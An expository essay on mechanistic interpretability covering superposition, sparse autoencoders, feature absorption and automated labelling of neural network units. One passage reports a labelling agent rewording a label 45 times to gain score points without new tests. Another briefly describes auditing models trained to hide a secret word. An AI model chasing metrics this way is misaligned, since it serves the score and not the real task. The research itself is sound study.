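# Assigning content to learned features of neural networks, and whether one concept can have several causal grounds

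## Features, contents and causal grounds

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. People design a network's training procedure, but they do not decide what the network comes to represent, or where, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. Much of this work produces short claims, such as that one neuron stands for plural nouns or that a certain direction stands for Texas. Such a claim is useful if it is true, because researchers who have found the right part can monitor or change it. But the claim assigns a meaning to a quantity inside a machine, and it is not obvious what would make it true. The network may also represent "plural noun" in more than one place, or for more than one reason.

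### The parts of a language model

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each token. Training adjusts the network's *weights*, which are numbers that stay fixed afterwards. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes on the way from a text to its output, so they differ from text to text. A list of d activations is a point in d-dimensional space. A *direction* is a vector in that space, and it is more strongly active the further the activations lie along it.

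The computation runs through a stack of *layers*, 12 of them in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 80 in the larger LLaMA-2-70B. The *residual stream* is the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer for each token. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's update (leaving out a rescaling step) as

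h_new = h_old + Attn(h_old) + MLP(h′),

where h′ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. Since everything enters by addition, the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the sum of all earlier contributions, and a researcher can ask what each one put in.

*Attention heads* move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens in the text and adds a weighted mixture of their information to that token's stream. The *multi-layer perceptron*, or MLP, works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The classic function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language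 Models* (2025) illustrates how heads and MLPs divide the work with the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. A head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one token's stream, and an MLP combines the two into a representation of that particular bridge.

The entries of the MLP's longer list are its *neurons*. The word has a clear sense there because ReLU acts on each entry separately, which makes the axes special. The residual stream has no such special axes, since one could rotate them, undo the rotation in the surrounding weights, and have the same model in different coordinates. So researchers have to look for directions in the stream, and the architecture doesn't provide a list of candidates.

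### Polysemanticity and superposition

A few neurons respond almost only to one property of the input. These are mostly in image models, where some neurons respond to curves at a certain angle and to little else. In language models, a neuron more often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names.

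One explanation is *superposition*: the network represents more features than it has dimensions to put them in, so the features have to share. Two dimensions are enough to see how this can work. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and needs to record three properties: that the text is French, that the token is a city name, that the token is computer code. It can give each a direction of length one, with 120 degrees between any two:

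- French: (−1, 0)
- city name: (0.5, 0.87)
- code: (0.5, −0.87)

When only a city name is present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activations with its direction. This gives 1 for "city name" and −0.5 for each of the other two features, which should read 0. These errors are called *interference*, and they occur because the directions overlap. A ReLU corrects them here by setting the negative readings to zero. When a city name and code are present together, the activations are (1, 0), and both features read 0.5 instead of 1. When all three features are present, their directions cancel and every feature reads 0.

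The scheme is therefore useful only if the features are *sparse*, meaning rarely present. If each feature appears independently on 5% of tokens, about 95% of the tokens with any feature have just one, and the scheme makes no error on those. The scheme also produces polysemanticity. The first neuron rises by 0.5 for a city name and by the same amount for code, so someone who looked only at that neuron would conclude that it mixes two unrelated topics.

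Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. They trained small networks to compress a list x of artificial features through a narrower layer and rebuild it as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where each column of W is the direction of one feature. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network whose features were always present kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, superposition gave no advantage. For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle above, in which each feature has two thirds of a dimension to itself by the paper's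 measure. High-dimensional spaces have room for far more features than this example suggests, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions that fit into n dimensions grows exponentially with n.

It is less certain how much of this carries over to large language models. Elhage and colleagues were unsure what to generalise from such small networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that such neurons also appear when the feature directions are perpendicular to each other but at an angle to the neurons. For example, if two perpendicular features in two dimensions are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons, each neuron responds to both features, even though there are enough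 dimensions for each feature to have its own.

Some neurons that appear to mix concepts may be responding to a shared word. For example, a neuron that fires for both a bank that lends money and the bank of a river looks polysemantic, but it might only be detecting the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, distinguished these possibilities using 407 ambiguous words and nine models. They measured how similar neuron activity was between sentences that shared a word but not its meaning, and between sentences that shared a meaning but not the word. Similarity was higher for the shared word in every model, averaging 0.117 in LLaMA-2-70B, compared with 0.076 for the shared meaning. The number of concepts a neuron appears to respond to therefore depends partly on what the observer counts as one concept.

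### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that no neuron marks out, somebody has to find the directions. The most common tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers,

z = f(h),

and the decoder rebuilds the activations from that list,

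ĥ = b + Dz.

Each entry of z is a *latent*. Each column of the matrix D, the *dictionary*, is the direction that belongs to one latent, and b is a constant offset. In its plainest form the encoder is a matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, so that latents are never negative. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual training objective as the average, over many activations, of

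‖h − b − Dz‖² + λ Ω(z).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes using too many latents at once. The standard penalty is the sum of the latents' absolute values. Counting the nonzero latents would be more natural, but that count doesn't change when a nonzero latent changes slightly, so gradient descent can't use it. With the standard penalty, an SAE could shrink all its latents and lengthen the columns of D to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the latents sparser. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each column at one.

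In the toy layer, an SAE with the three directions above as its dictionary and b = 0 can rebuild (0.5, 0.87) in more than one way. It can set "city name" to 1 and the others to 0, or it can set "city name" to 2 and the others to 1, because the three directions add up to zero. Both codes rebuild the activations perfectly, but the first has a penalty of 1 and the second a penalty of 4. Only the penalty favours the first code, which matches what was in the text.

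However, the objective rewards good reconstruction from few latents and has no term for meaning. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat it as a separate question whether the dictionary matches the structure the researcher was after. The right directions were given in advance here, but they are unknown in a real model, where a latent is a candidate for interpretation just as a neuron is. *Unit* will refer to any such candidate: a neuron, a direction, an SAE latent, or a group of these.

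### Vehicle and content

In the toy layer, "feature" could mean either a property of the text, that it is French, or the direction (−1, 0) inside the network. Philosophers call the direction a *vehicle*, an internal state that represents something, and the property its *content*, what the vehicle represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both vehicles and contents, sometimes within one paper. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post by a philosopher who works on minds and brains, collects examples. In an influential 2020 article on circuits, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that weights connect features, which can only be true of vehicles. They also wrote that a network has many neurons for recognising "dog related features", meaning properties of dogs. Elhage and colleagues mostly meant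 contents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but at times called the detector itself a feature. Later definitions still differ. For Barez and colleagues, a feature is a geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) count any subspace as a feature and leave open whether it means anything.

The two senses go with different research questions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that asking which contents a model represents is different from asking which of its parts carry them. A compromise keeps most of the customary usage: a *feature* is a unit taken to stand for some property, a *label* is the short description that a person or another model gives it, and a *concept* is the category that the label names. Barez and colleagues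 also allow concepts for which people have no word. The label is therefore a hypothesis about the feature's content and can be false.

A feature that has content can also be wrong. Suppose a unit is active on "dogs", "tables" and "news", and inactive on "sheep" in "many sheep". If its content is *plural noun*, the unit is wrong twice, since "news" is singular and these sheep are plural. If its content is *noun ending in s*, the unit has made no mistake. The activations are the same on both readings, but the standard for counting them as right or wrong is different, and a list of activations does not contain that standard.

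### The two questions

Researchers who say that a unit means "plural noun" can draw on two basic kinds of evidence: the texts on which the unit is active, and how the output changes when somebody alters the unit. Labels often rest on the first kind alone. Joshi and colleagues observe that even if a label predicts where a unit will be active on new text, this does not show that the unit plays the corresponding part in the computation. Some labels fail even to predict activity. Ait Hou and Hwa describe a latent in an SAE for GPT-2 whose published automatic label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It fires on 47.5% of all inputs, and for 232 different ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". They conclude that it encodes word form. That seems premature, because a latent that responds alike to "foot" and "church" does little to detect either word.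 The evidence counts against the published label however the latent is interpreted, but it does not establish a better one. The practical difficulty of labelling units also raises the philosophical question of whether inputs, outputs, training examples or relations to other representational vehicles fix what a unit represents.

The second question is whether one concept could have several *causal grounds*, assuming the network does have the concept. A causal ground is whatever causes the network to have the concept, and it can be a mechanism now at work or a history of training.

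A person can recognise a friend by face or by voice, and can use either when the other is missing. A network might likewise have two mechanisms for marking a word as plural, using the final letter for "dogs" and the preceding word "many" for "sheep". To describe a mechanism, researchers usually propose a *circuit*, a selection of the network's components and the connections between them. Finding one circuit does not show that it is the only one. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can find a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. This also affects the first question, because if a second pathway can take over, removing a unit may change nothing even though the network normally uses it.

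Training histories can differ much as children differ in how they learn what a cousin is. One child hears the definition, "the child of an aunt or uncle." Another meets many people whom the family calls cousins and picks up the pattern. A third learns both ways, and either might have been enough. In a network, the corresponding sources for "plural noun" might be ordinary prose and grammar exercises.

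The two kinds of ground can differ in number, so counting the mechanisms in a trained network does not show how many histories produced them. Both lessons may have contributed to a single mechanism for telling who is a cousin. Or the network may have learned both the final letter and the word "many" from a single body of text, which would give two mechanisms the same history.

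## Choosing which part of the network to describe

Researchers have to pick a part of a network before they can label that part. The label "plural noun" could describe one neuron, a direction in the residual stream, or forty latents taken together. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

### The candidate units

A single neuron is the easiest unit to study, because researchers don't have to search for it or train anything. The network itself computes the neuron's activation and passes it on, so a claim about what the neuron contributes refers to a definite part of the network. The drawback is polysemanticity, meaning that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Neurons are therefore better suited to claims about the neurons themselves, such as what the network would lose without them, than to claims about where the network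 represents a concept.

Researchers who already have a concept in mind can use labelled examples to find a direction for it. The simplest method is the *difference of means*: average the activations on examples with the concept, average them on examples without it, and subtract. Take the toy layer with three features in two dimensions, and four tokens:

- city name: (0.5, 0.87)
- city name within code: (1, 0)
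- code: (0.5, −0.87)
- none of the three features: (0, 0)

The mean for the two city names is (0.75, 0.435), and the mean for the other two tokens is (0.25, −0.435). The difference is (0.5, 0.87), which is the layer's direction for city names. Code cancels out because it occurs once in each group.

Now suppose that the two tokens without a city name had both been French. Their activations would be (−1, 0) and, for the one in code, (−0.5, −0.87), so the difference of means would be (1.5, 0.87). This direction mixes "city name" with "not French". A French city name has activations (−0.5, 0.87), and their dot product with the new direction is zero, the same as for a token with none of the three features. The difference of means reflects every feature whose average differs between the two groups, so the researcher has to balance the groups on everything except the city name.

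A *linear probe* also starts from labelled examples. It is a linear classifier, usually a logistic regression, that turns an activation vector h into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c)).

Training adjusts w and c until p fits the labels. The trained w is the direction. An accurate probe shows that the concept can be read from the activations. Joshi and colleagues describe a probe that predicts from one layer whether a chatbot will refuse a request. The probe's success doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, since earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both this layer and the refusal.

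Directions from labelled data are therefore suited to claims about whether information on a known concept is available. They also work well for *steering*, where researchers add a direction to the activations to change the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. A difference of means in the residual stream scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while a difference of means computed with an SAE scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not have caused the whole gap.

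Neither method can find a concept that nobody thought to label. An SAE can, so its latents are better suited to exploration. Each latent has a decoder vector, which is its direction in the dictionary, and an encoder vector, which determines when it is active. These two vectors can point in different directions.

An SAE describes a state, because it rebuilds the same activations that it receives. A *transcoder* describes a step of the computation. It takes the input of a component, typically an MLP, and learns to predict the component's output through a sparse layer of latents. With h′ as the input, the training objective differs from an SAE's only in its target, the MLP's output:

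‖MLP(h′) − b − Dz‖² + λ Ω(z).

Each latent in a transcoder connects a condition on the MLP's input to a contribution to its output. This suits claims such as "when 'Golden Gate' and 'Bridge' are both in the stream, this MLP adds a representation of that particular bridge". But the transcoder is a substitute for the MLP, and the MLP may compute its output by different steps even when the two outputs match closely.

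Some concepts need more than one direction. Weekdays form a cycle, with Sunday next to Monday. Positions along a single line can't reproduce that cycle, but points around a loop in two dimensions can. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) mentions an earlier finding that a cluster of SAE latents for GPT-2 reconstructed a cycle for the names of weekdays. A claim about how the network represents the order of the days is then about a plane, or the curve within it.

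A smooth curve or surface of this kind is a *manifold*. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an SAE can capture one. A compact group of latents can span the whole manifold, or many latents can each cover a small region. Someone who labelled these regional latents one at a time might write "Saturday and Sunday" and "midweek" and never notice that the days form a loop.

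The remaining candidate is a group of latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, select groups with a *k-sparse probe*. They first train a probe on all latents, penalizing large weights, then keep the k latents with the largest weights and train a new probe on those alone. If accuracy rises sharply from k = 1 to k = 2, the second latent covers cases that the first misses. A group is suitable when the claim is that the dictionary as a whole captures a concept, since one concept can have a family of latents.

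### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Whoever trains an SAE also chooses the size of its dictionary, and this choice affects which concepts appear to be present. In *feature splitting*, one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters in a larger SAE. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens that start with "l" and "L". They don't regard this as a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to find and either level of detail may be useful.

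A larger dictionary can also combine concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE with six latents activates two of them for a blue square, while an SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, activates only one, so the sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE. The label "blue square" would then correctly describe when a latent is active, although the network represents blue and square separately.

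*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied it using spelling, where the right answer is always known. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S. It is inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word and a linear probe on the same activations classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active there instead.

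A small calculation shows why training leads to this. Let s be a direction of length one for "starts with S", and let w be a perpendicular direction of length one for everything else the network represents about "short". The activations are s on a word like "sheep" (leaving out what is specific to sheep) and s + w on "short". With s and w as the dictionary, "short" needs both latents at 1, for a penalty of 2. Now replace w in the dictionary with (s + w)/√2. A single latent at √2 rebuilds "short" perfectly, and the penalty falls to about 1.41. The encoder only has to compute

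- latent 1: ReLU((s − w)·h), which is 1 on "sheep" and 0 on "short"
- latent 2: ReLU(√2 w·h), which is 0 on "sheep" and 1.41 on "short".

The dot product of s with the activations is 1 on both words, so a probe along s would classify both correctly. The "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short" because the other latent has absorbed its part of the reconstruction, not because the network failed to represent the S.

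Chanin and colleagues checked that the absorbed part affects the model's output. Setting latent 1085 to zero damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent did. After they removed the latent's component along the probe's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption requires a hierarchy in which the narrow feature never occurs without the broad one, as the word "short" never occurs without its initial S. In a toy experiment with four known features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. The same study tested hundreds of language-model SAEs and found absorption in all of them, with more in larger and sparser dictionaries. Training on more data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*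 (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs trained on 1% to 10% of the usual data often had less absorption than those trained on all of it.

### Whether SAEs agree with one another

If the latents of an SAE were the network's own units, a second SAE should find them too. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its units breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness with eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, whose dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. They compared latents by the *cosine similarity* of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding latents without a counterpart to the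 smaller SAE generally improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information entirely.

One test of whether latents are atomic used a second SAE, trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts with labels such as "Science & Scientists", "Famous People" and "German". Given the labels of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, but the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The result shows that many latents resemble combinations of others, but it doesn't show that the network builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

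Researchers choose an SAE's size deliberately, but the *random seed*, which sets its weights before training, is not supposed to matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small research model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% were for larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B.

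When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore lack latents that a person would find meaningful.

The earlier *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found that SAE training was robust to a change of seed. The type of SAE probably explains much of the difference. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for SAEs with ReLU encoders and the standard penalty than for *TopK* SAEs, which set all but the k most active latents to zero for each token.

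Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test with 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears. They called a latent stable if it had a close match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About half were stable and a tenth were unstable. The comparison between types of SAE shows what is lost in exchange for stability. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set the latent to zero below it.

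| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with standard penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Unstable latents mattered less. They were active less often, usually on fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when four times as many of them were removed as stable ones. Their individual directions differed across seeds, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every SAE. This would be expected if the subspace had no preferred axes and each SAE learned a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, though they do not claim that it produces all of them. Where it does, a claim about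 the subspace would hold for every seed, unlike a claim about one latent, which would hold for only one SAE.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee the same latents either. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A TopK variant trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference, but only 2.2% of its latents met Paulo and Belrose's criterion for being shared. With 50 million tokens, 28.9% did.

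### The strong feature hypothesis

Many researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually list everything a network represents. A complete list might let them check that a model will never lie. This hope depends on what critics call the *strong feature hypothesis*: all of a network's computation decomposes into features, each feature lies along one direction, and a person can name each feature without looking at the rest of the network. The weaker claim that networks represent *some* properties along directions has good support. Researchers have found many such directions, and changing the activations along some of them changes the output as expected. But a large part of the network's computation could still work differently.

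The disagreement between SAEs is weaker evidence against the strong hypothesis than it seems. In the toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the data consisted of four features along four directions, but the SAE failed to recover them once two of them formed a hierarchy. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the training objective, which has many local optima. A defender of the strong hypothesis can therefore say that the features exist and that SAEs are a poor way to find them. This reply is fair, but it weakens the case for the hypothesis, because the success of SAEs was a large part of the reason to believe it.

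The circular arrangement of weekdays contradicts the hypothesis's claim that each feature is a single direction. The hypothesis could allow features with several dimensions, but it would then need a rule for which subspaces count as features. Without such a rule it would be trivially true, because the entire activation space is itself a subspace.

The part about names faces a different objection. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. The counter has a clear role, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and a list of the inputs on which it reads 7 would make no sense to anyone who hadn't seen the loop. Networks may also have such variables, and each could lie along a single direction and still have no name that makes sense in isolation.

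A network might also follow a rule without having a state that represents it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. A chess program probably needs to represent the board, but it doesn't need to represent the rule that knights move in an L-shape, because many small calculations could together produce only legal knight moves. Some of the computation has to work this way. If the program did represent the rule, it would still need a process to apply it, and that process can't always depend on another represented rule. A complete list of features would leave out this part of the computation.

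These objections make it unlikely that the strong hypothesis is true of everything in a network, but they do not establish how much of a given network it describes correctly. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They recommend training SAEs of several sizes and using the one that best suits the task.

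## Writing a description from what activates the unit and what it changes

After choosing a unit, researchers have to describe what it stands for. Early methods for image models picked the words from a fixed list. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes one such method, Network Dissection. It compared the regions of a picture where a unit's activation was in its highest 1% with the regions where a separate model had detected a concept, such as snow or fur. The match score was the area the two regions shared divided by the total area they covered. If the unit's region and the snow each covered 100 pixels and shared 80 of them, the score was 80/120, or 0.67. The method could not find concepts that weren't on the list.

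In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the list with a language model. GPT-4 read texts that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and described what they had in common. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that many later teams adopted this approach and extended it from neurons to SAE latents.

### The automated procedure

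The standard procedure now has five steps:

1. Run the network over a large corpus and record the unit's activation on every token.
2. Collect excerpts in which the unit is active, including weak activations as well as the strongest.
3. Mark the tokens on which the unit is active.
4. Show the marked excerpts to a language model and ask it for a label.
5. Test the label on excerpts that the labelling model has not seen, including some in which the unit is inactive.

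EleutherAI, a research group, published an open-source version in July 2024. In one of its examples, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a reasonable label would be "idioms". To test a label, EleutherAI used five excerpts from each tenth of the latent's activation range and twenty random excerpts where the latent was inactive. It estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Delphi, EleutherAI's library for this work, has since become a common baseline. The public website Neuronpedia displays labels that language models wrote from activating excerpts.

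In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort a latent's excerpts into four bands by activation strength and take five from each. They also collect labels from three language models and treat agreement between them as a sign of reliability, while noting that the models may share a bias. EleutherAI tried giving the labelling model activation strengths and asking it for step-by-step reasoning, but the scores hardly improved and the labels tended to become vague.

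### What the excerpts leave out

Many pipelines have used only the excerpts that activate a unit most strongly, which can make a label too narrow. EleutherAI mentions a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the strongest excerpts all contain "don't stop", the label will leave out "won't". EleutherAI found that labels based on the strongest excerpts did worse on weaker activations than labels based on excerpts sampled evenly across activation strengths.

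Sampling evenly across activation strengths is also difficult, because weak activations are often messy. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who studied labelling in an autumn 2025 research programme, found that activations below the top range made up more than 98% of the total and looked much noisier. EleutherAI suspects that weak activations are less related to the concept a latent captures. If so, a label that accommodates them partly describes noise. But researchers need some idea of what the latent stands for to decide which activations are noise, and the label was supposed to provide that idea.

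A unit's description can also depend on the corpus. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) cites that work for the finding that different datasets can lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same unit. For example, the first neuron in the toy layer responds equally to city names and computer code. The procedure would label it "city names" if the corpus consisted of travel guides and "computer code" if it consisted of programming manuals. Held-out excerpts from the same corpus would not reveal the mistake.

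A corpus with both kinds of text would reveal both meanings, but a single label would then have to combine them or be vague, such as "specialized terms". A recent method called PRISM instead gives each unit several labels.

Even with a large and varied corpus, the labelling model misses exceptions because it reads only excerpts in which the unit is active. An expert working with Kim and colleagues noticed a latent in Gemma-2-9B that was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". It appeared to cover every such word except "state", which had its own latent. Both labels were accurate for the excerpts, and the expert saw the odd division only by comparing the two latents. This resembles the absorption of "short" by a separate latent.

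### What the unit promotes

Some units are hard to interpret from the inputs that activate them. EleutherAI describes a latent in a small Pythia model that activated on prepositions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common. The labelling model could not find a pattern until it also received the words that the latent made more likely to come next, which were "her", "she", "herself" and other forms of the same feminine pronoun.

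Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two ways to write labels from such effects. Both use the *logits*, the scores from which a language model computes the probability of each possible next token. To get the logits, the model rescales the final residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix W_U with one row per token. Their first method, VocabProj, does the same to the unit's direction v:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v),

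where LayerNorm is the rescaling step. The highest entries of w belong to the tokens that the unit promotes most directly, and the lowest to those it suppresses. A language model then writes a label from the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens. This takes only one matrix multiplication, but it ignores anything that later layers do with the unit's contribution. It works less well for units in early layers, as one would expect.

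The second method, TokenChange, accounts for the later layers. It runs the model on 32 short random prompts, sets the unit to a high value, and averages the change in each token's logit. The labelling model receives the tokens that changed most.

A description of a unit may need to draw on both what activates it and what it changes. One latent that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied is active mainly on text about business and competition, and it promotes words related to war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" describes it well, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The latent can still have a single content. Smoke sets off a fire alarm and the alarm sends people outside, and both facts help show what the alarm signals.

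Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-side labels with output-side labels from VocabProj for 100 latents in Gemma-2-2B. The two labels were similar for 41% of latents and complementary for 23%, as with business and war. The output-side label named a broader concept for another 23%, and the two had no clear relation for the remaining 13%. The comparison included only labels that had passed tests on both sides, so these proportions describe fairly easy cases.

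Across a larger sample from several models, input-side labels better predicted which texts activate a unit, while output-side labels better predicted how amplifying the unit changes generated text. The difference was often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results.

Researchers can also write output-side labels for units that the corpus never activates, which they call *dead*. Up to 29% of latents were dead in some SAEs for Gemma-2. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-side evidence to construct prompts for dead latents, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLPs. In 73% of the successful cases, a start-of-text marker and one other token were enough, while sentences written by a language model worked in 12%. The experiment shows that many of these latents *can* be active, but gives less evidence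 about whether they have any role in normal text.

### Agents and human experts

A person who doubts a label can write new sentences and see whether the unit responds. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to do this automatically. Before building it, they reviewed Delphi's labels for 50 latents in Gemma-2-2B and judged 19 inadequate. Seven had the wrong breadth, seven described the input of a latent that the researchers thought was about the output, two were false, and three were hard to read. One of the false labels was "short substrings", for a latent that was active on tokens ending in "u".

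Their agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could fetch excerpts from any part of the activation range, write sentences to test a hypothesis, amplify the latent and revise its label. In one case, its hypothesis was that a latent responded to the word "video". It wrote sentences about music videos, but the latent stayed inactive on them, and the agent concluded that the latent was about recorded evidence. In another case, Delphi had attributed a latent's activity to the preposition "on", and the agent correctly traced the activity to nouns related to television.

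These successes did not raise the average. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sources of labels on 27 latents, using scores for how well a label predicts the unit's activity:

| Source of the label | Average score | Latents on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 67.6% | 1 |

This is partly because the agent pursued higher scores. It reworded one latent's label 45 times in a row to gain two points, without testing anything new. It also rarely used its tools for studying a latent's effects on output, because describing those effects did not improve the scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the latents they examined need a description of their output effects.

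The low result for human experts is harder to interpret. For one latent, the experts wrote that it was active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Their description scored 59% on one measure, compared with 97.5% for Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'". Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' labels were more accurate and that the language model scoring them handled the extra detail poorly. That is plausible for this latent, but they judged accuracy by their own criteria, and 27 latents is a small sample. EleutherAI had earlier found human and automated labels to be similar, though one person had labelled only 35 latents for that comparison.

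Better labelling may not help if the unit has no clear pattern. Kim and colleagues asked three experts to find out why labels failed in an SAE with 16,384 latents. Among the latents they inspected themselves, the experts blamed noisy activity 61 times, and 20 times they blamed the labelling models for missing a pattern. The software had steered them towards typical and ambiguous cases, so these figures do not estimate how common each problem is. The experts' categories also did not cover effects on the output, and some of the noisy latents may have had a clear effect. The Pythia latent for feminine pronouns, for example, would have looked noisy to anyone who read only its excerpts.

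### Putting activations into words

Another approach is to give activations directly to a language model and train it to describe them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations from another copy of the same model. The question contains placeholder tokens, and an early layer of the oracle adds the activation vector v to the stream h at each placeholder:

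h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The factor ‖h‖ gives the added vector the same length as h, so that vectors from different sources have a comparable effect. The oracles learned from about a million training examples to answer questions about a chatbot's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the text that produced the activations.

The oracles then had to find information that was not in the text. In one test, researchers had trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracles matched or beat the best competing method on three of the four such auditing tasks.

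However, an activation from a particular text usually contains many features, and describing it is different from saying what one unit stands for across all texts. Karvonen and colleagues also tried training their oracles to interpret SAE latents, but dropped this after mixed results.

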